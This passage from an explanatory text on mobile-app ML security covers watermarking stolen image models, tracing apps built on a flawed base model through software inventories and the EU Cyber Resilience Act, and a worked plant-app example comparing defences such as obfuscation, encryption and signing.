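### Watermarks for stolen models

Watermarking helps owners detect stolen models after protection has failed. The owner changes a model so that it gives a secret, unusual answer to pictures with a particular mark. If another company's app gives the same answer to those pictures, it probably contains a stolen copy. A watermark uses the same mechanism as a backdoor, but the owner adds it deliberately.

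Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that an app store could add watermarks for developers who don't know how. The program extracts the model and uses the published definition of the TFLite format to build an editable version. It then calculates, without any training, which weights to change, and puts the app back together. If the store has no suitable pictures for the calculation, the program makes some from a public dataset.

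In tests on MobileNetV2, InceptionV3 and EfficientNetV2 with four image collections, the watermark worked more than 80% of the time. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, accuracy could fall by up to 12.76% when the program had no information about the model's categories, which is a large loss for a medical app. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also ran the program on 403 apps from Google Play and watermarked 327 (81.14%). Unknown decryption functions and protections against repackaging caused most of the failures.

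Watermarks are useful for models built on the same base model because similarity alone can't prove theft. Two developers who freeze MobileNetV2 will have almost identical models without either copying the other. A secret mark added to one developer's finished model wouldn't appear in the other's unless someone had copied it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues caution that a thief can weaken this evidence by converting the model or changing how the app handles inputs and outputs.

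A watermark can help an owner prove that a rival stole a model, but it doesn't remove an inherited weakness. It is meant to change the model's output only for inputs that carry one secret mark, so the owner's app and the rival's will still misread the same altered pictures.

### Finding and repairing affected apps

To repair the apps affected by a flawed base model, someone must first find them, but records of a model's ancestry are often missing or are lost when the model is put into an app. Comparing weights can recover some of this information if the developer hasn't disguised the model. An app store that allowed ModelObfuscator would find it harder to warn developers, because the tool hides models from investigators as well as attackers.

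One proposed remedy is a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of the components in a program. CycloneDX, a common format for such inventories, has an entry type for machine-learning models and can record a component's ancestors. A useful entry for an app's model would name the exact version of the base model, the layers the developer retrained, and the tool and settings used for quantisation. With such entries, a store or developer could search for every app affected by a flaw. None of the defence studies above measured whether inventories lead to faster repairs.

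The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many software makers to keep an inventory of this kind. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027 and cover apps that companies sell or supply in the EU. The inventory must list at least the product's "top-level dependencies", the components it uses directly. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as something that consists of computer code. The library that runs a model clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a model file does, because the file contains a list of operations to run but consists mostly of numbers.

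Even if a model file counts, the minimum inventory might list only the finished model and not its base. Makers also have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout the product, and this duty could cover a flaw in a model whether or not the model has its own entry. A developer who wants to trace a flaw should still record the base model. The stores' signing rules don't provide that record, because a signature identifies the app's publisher and not the model's origin.

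Replacing the flawed base model takes the least work for an app built by feature extraction, because only the classifier has to be retrained. The old classifier can't be moved to the new base because its weights were fitted to the old features. However the app was built, the developer should run the original attack on the final phone version, because the new base may also descend from the flawed one.

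### A plant app with a frozen MobileNetV2

Suppose a small company makes an app that identifies poisonous plants. It freezes MobileNetV2, trains a new classifier and puts the result in the app as an ordinary .tflite file. The model's parametric similarity to the public MobileNetV2 is about 98.7%, so an attacker who extracts the file can easily identify the base. The table shows what each defence would change.

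| Defence | Step it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Reading the file and matching it to MobileNetV2 | Guessing the base, or copying the weights from memory |
| Encryption | Reading the stored file | Copying the decrypted model from memory |
| Similarity-unpairing | Reusing pictures computed on public MobileNetV2 | Attacking a copy of the app's own model |
| Voting with two unrelated models | Using a picture that fools only MobileNetV2 | Finding a picture that fools two of the three |
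| Signature and integrity checks | Swapping the model in a user's app | Fooling the genuine model, or poisoning the base beforehand |
| Watermark | Denying that a copy is stolen | Every attack on the original still works |
| Inventory entry and new base | Leaving a known flaw in the app | Attacks until users update, and flaws nobody has found |

The disguise would be the easiest of these to add. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on a MobileNet, 30 fake layers raised memory use from 33 to 55 megabytes. But MobileNet is so common in apps that an attacker would probably try it first even without reading the file. Similarity-unpairing would make that guess less useful, if it works for related apps at all. However, the company would have to unfreeze the base model and find enough plant pictures to retrain it.

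The company can start with the cheaper measures. It can check the signature on the MobileNetV2 download if there is one, sign the app, and record which version it used. These steps make it harder for someone to swap the model and let the company find out quickly whether a newly reported flaw in MobileNetV2 affects its app, but they don't make altered pictures less effective. To limit the harm from a wrong answer, the app could also tell users never to eat a plant based on a photograph.
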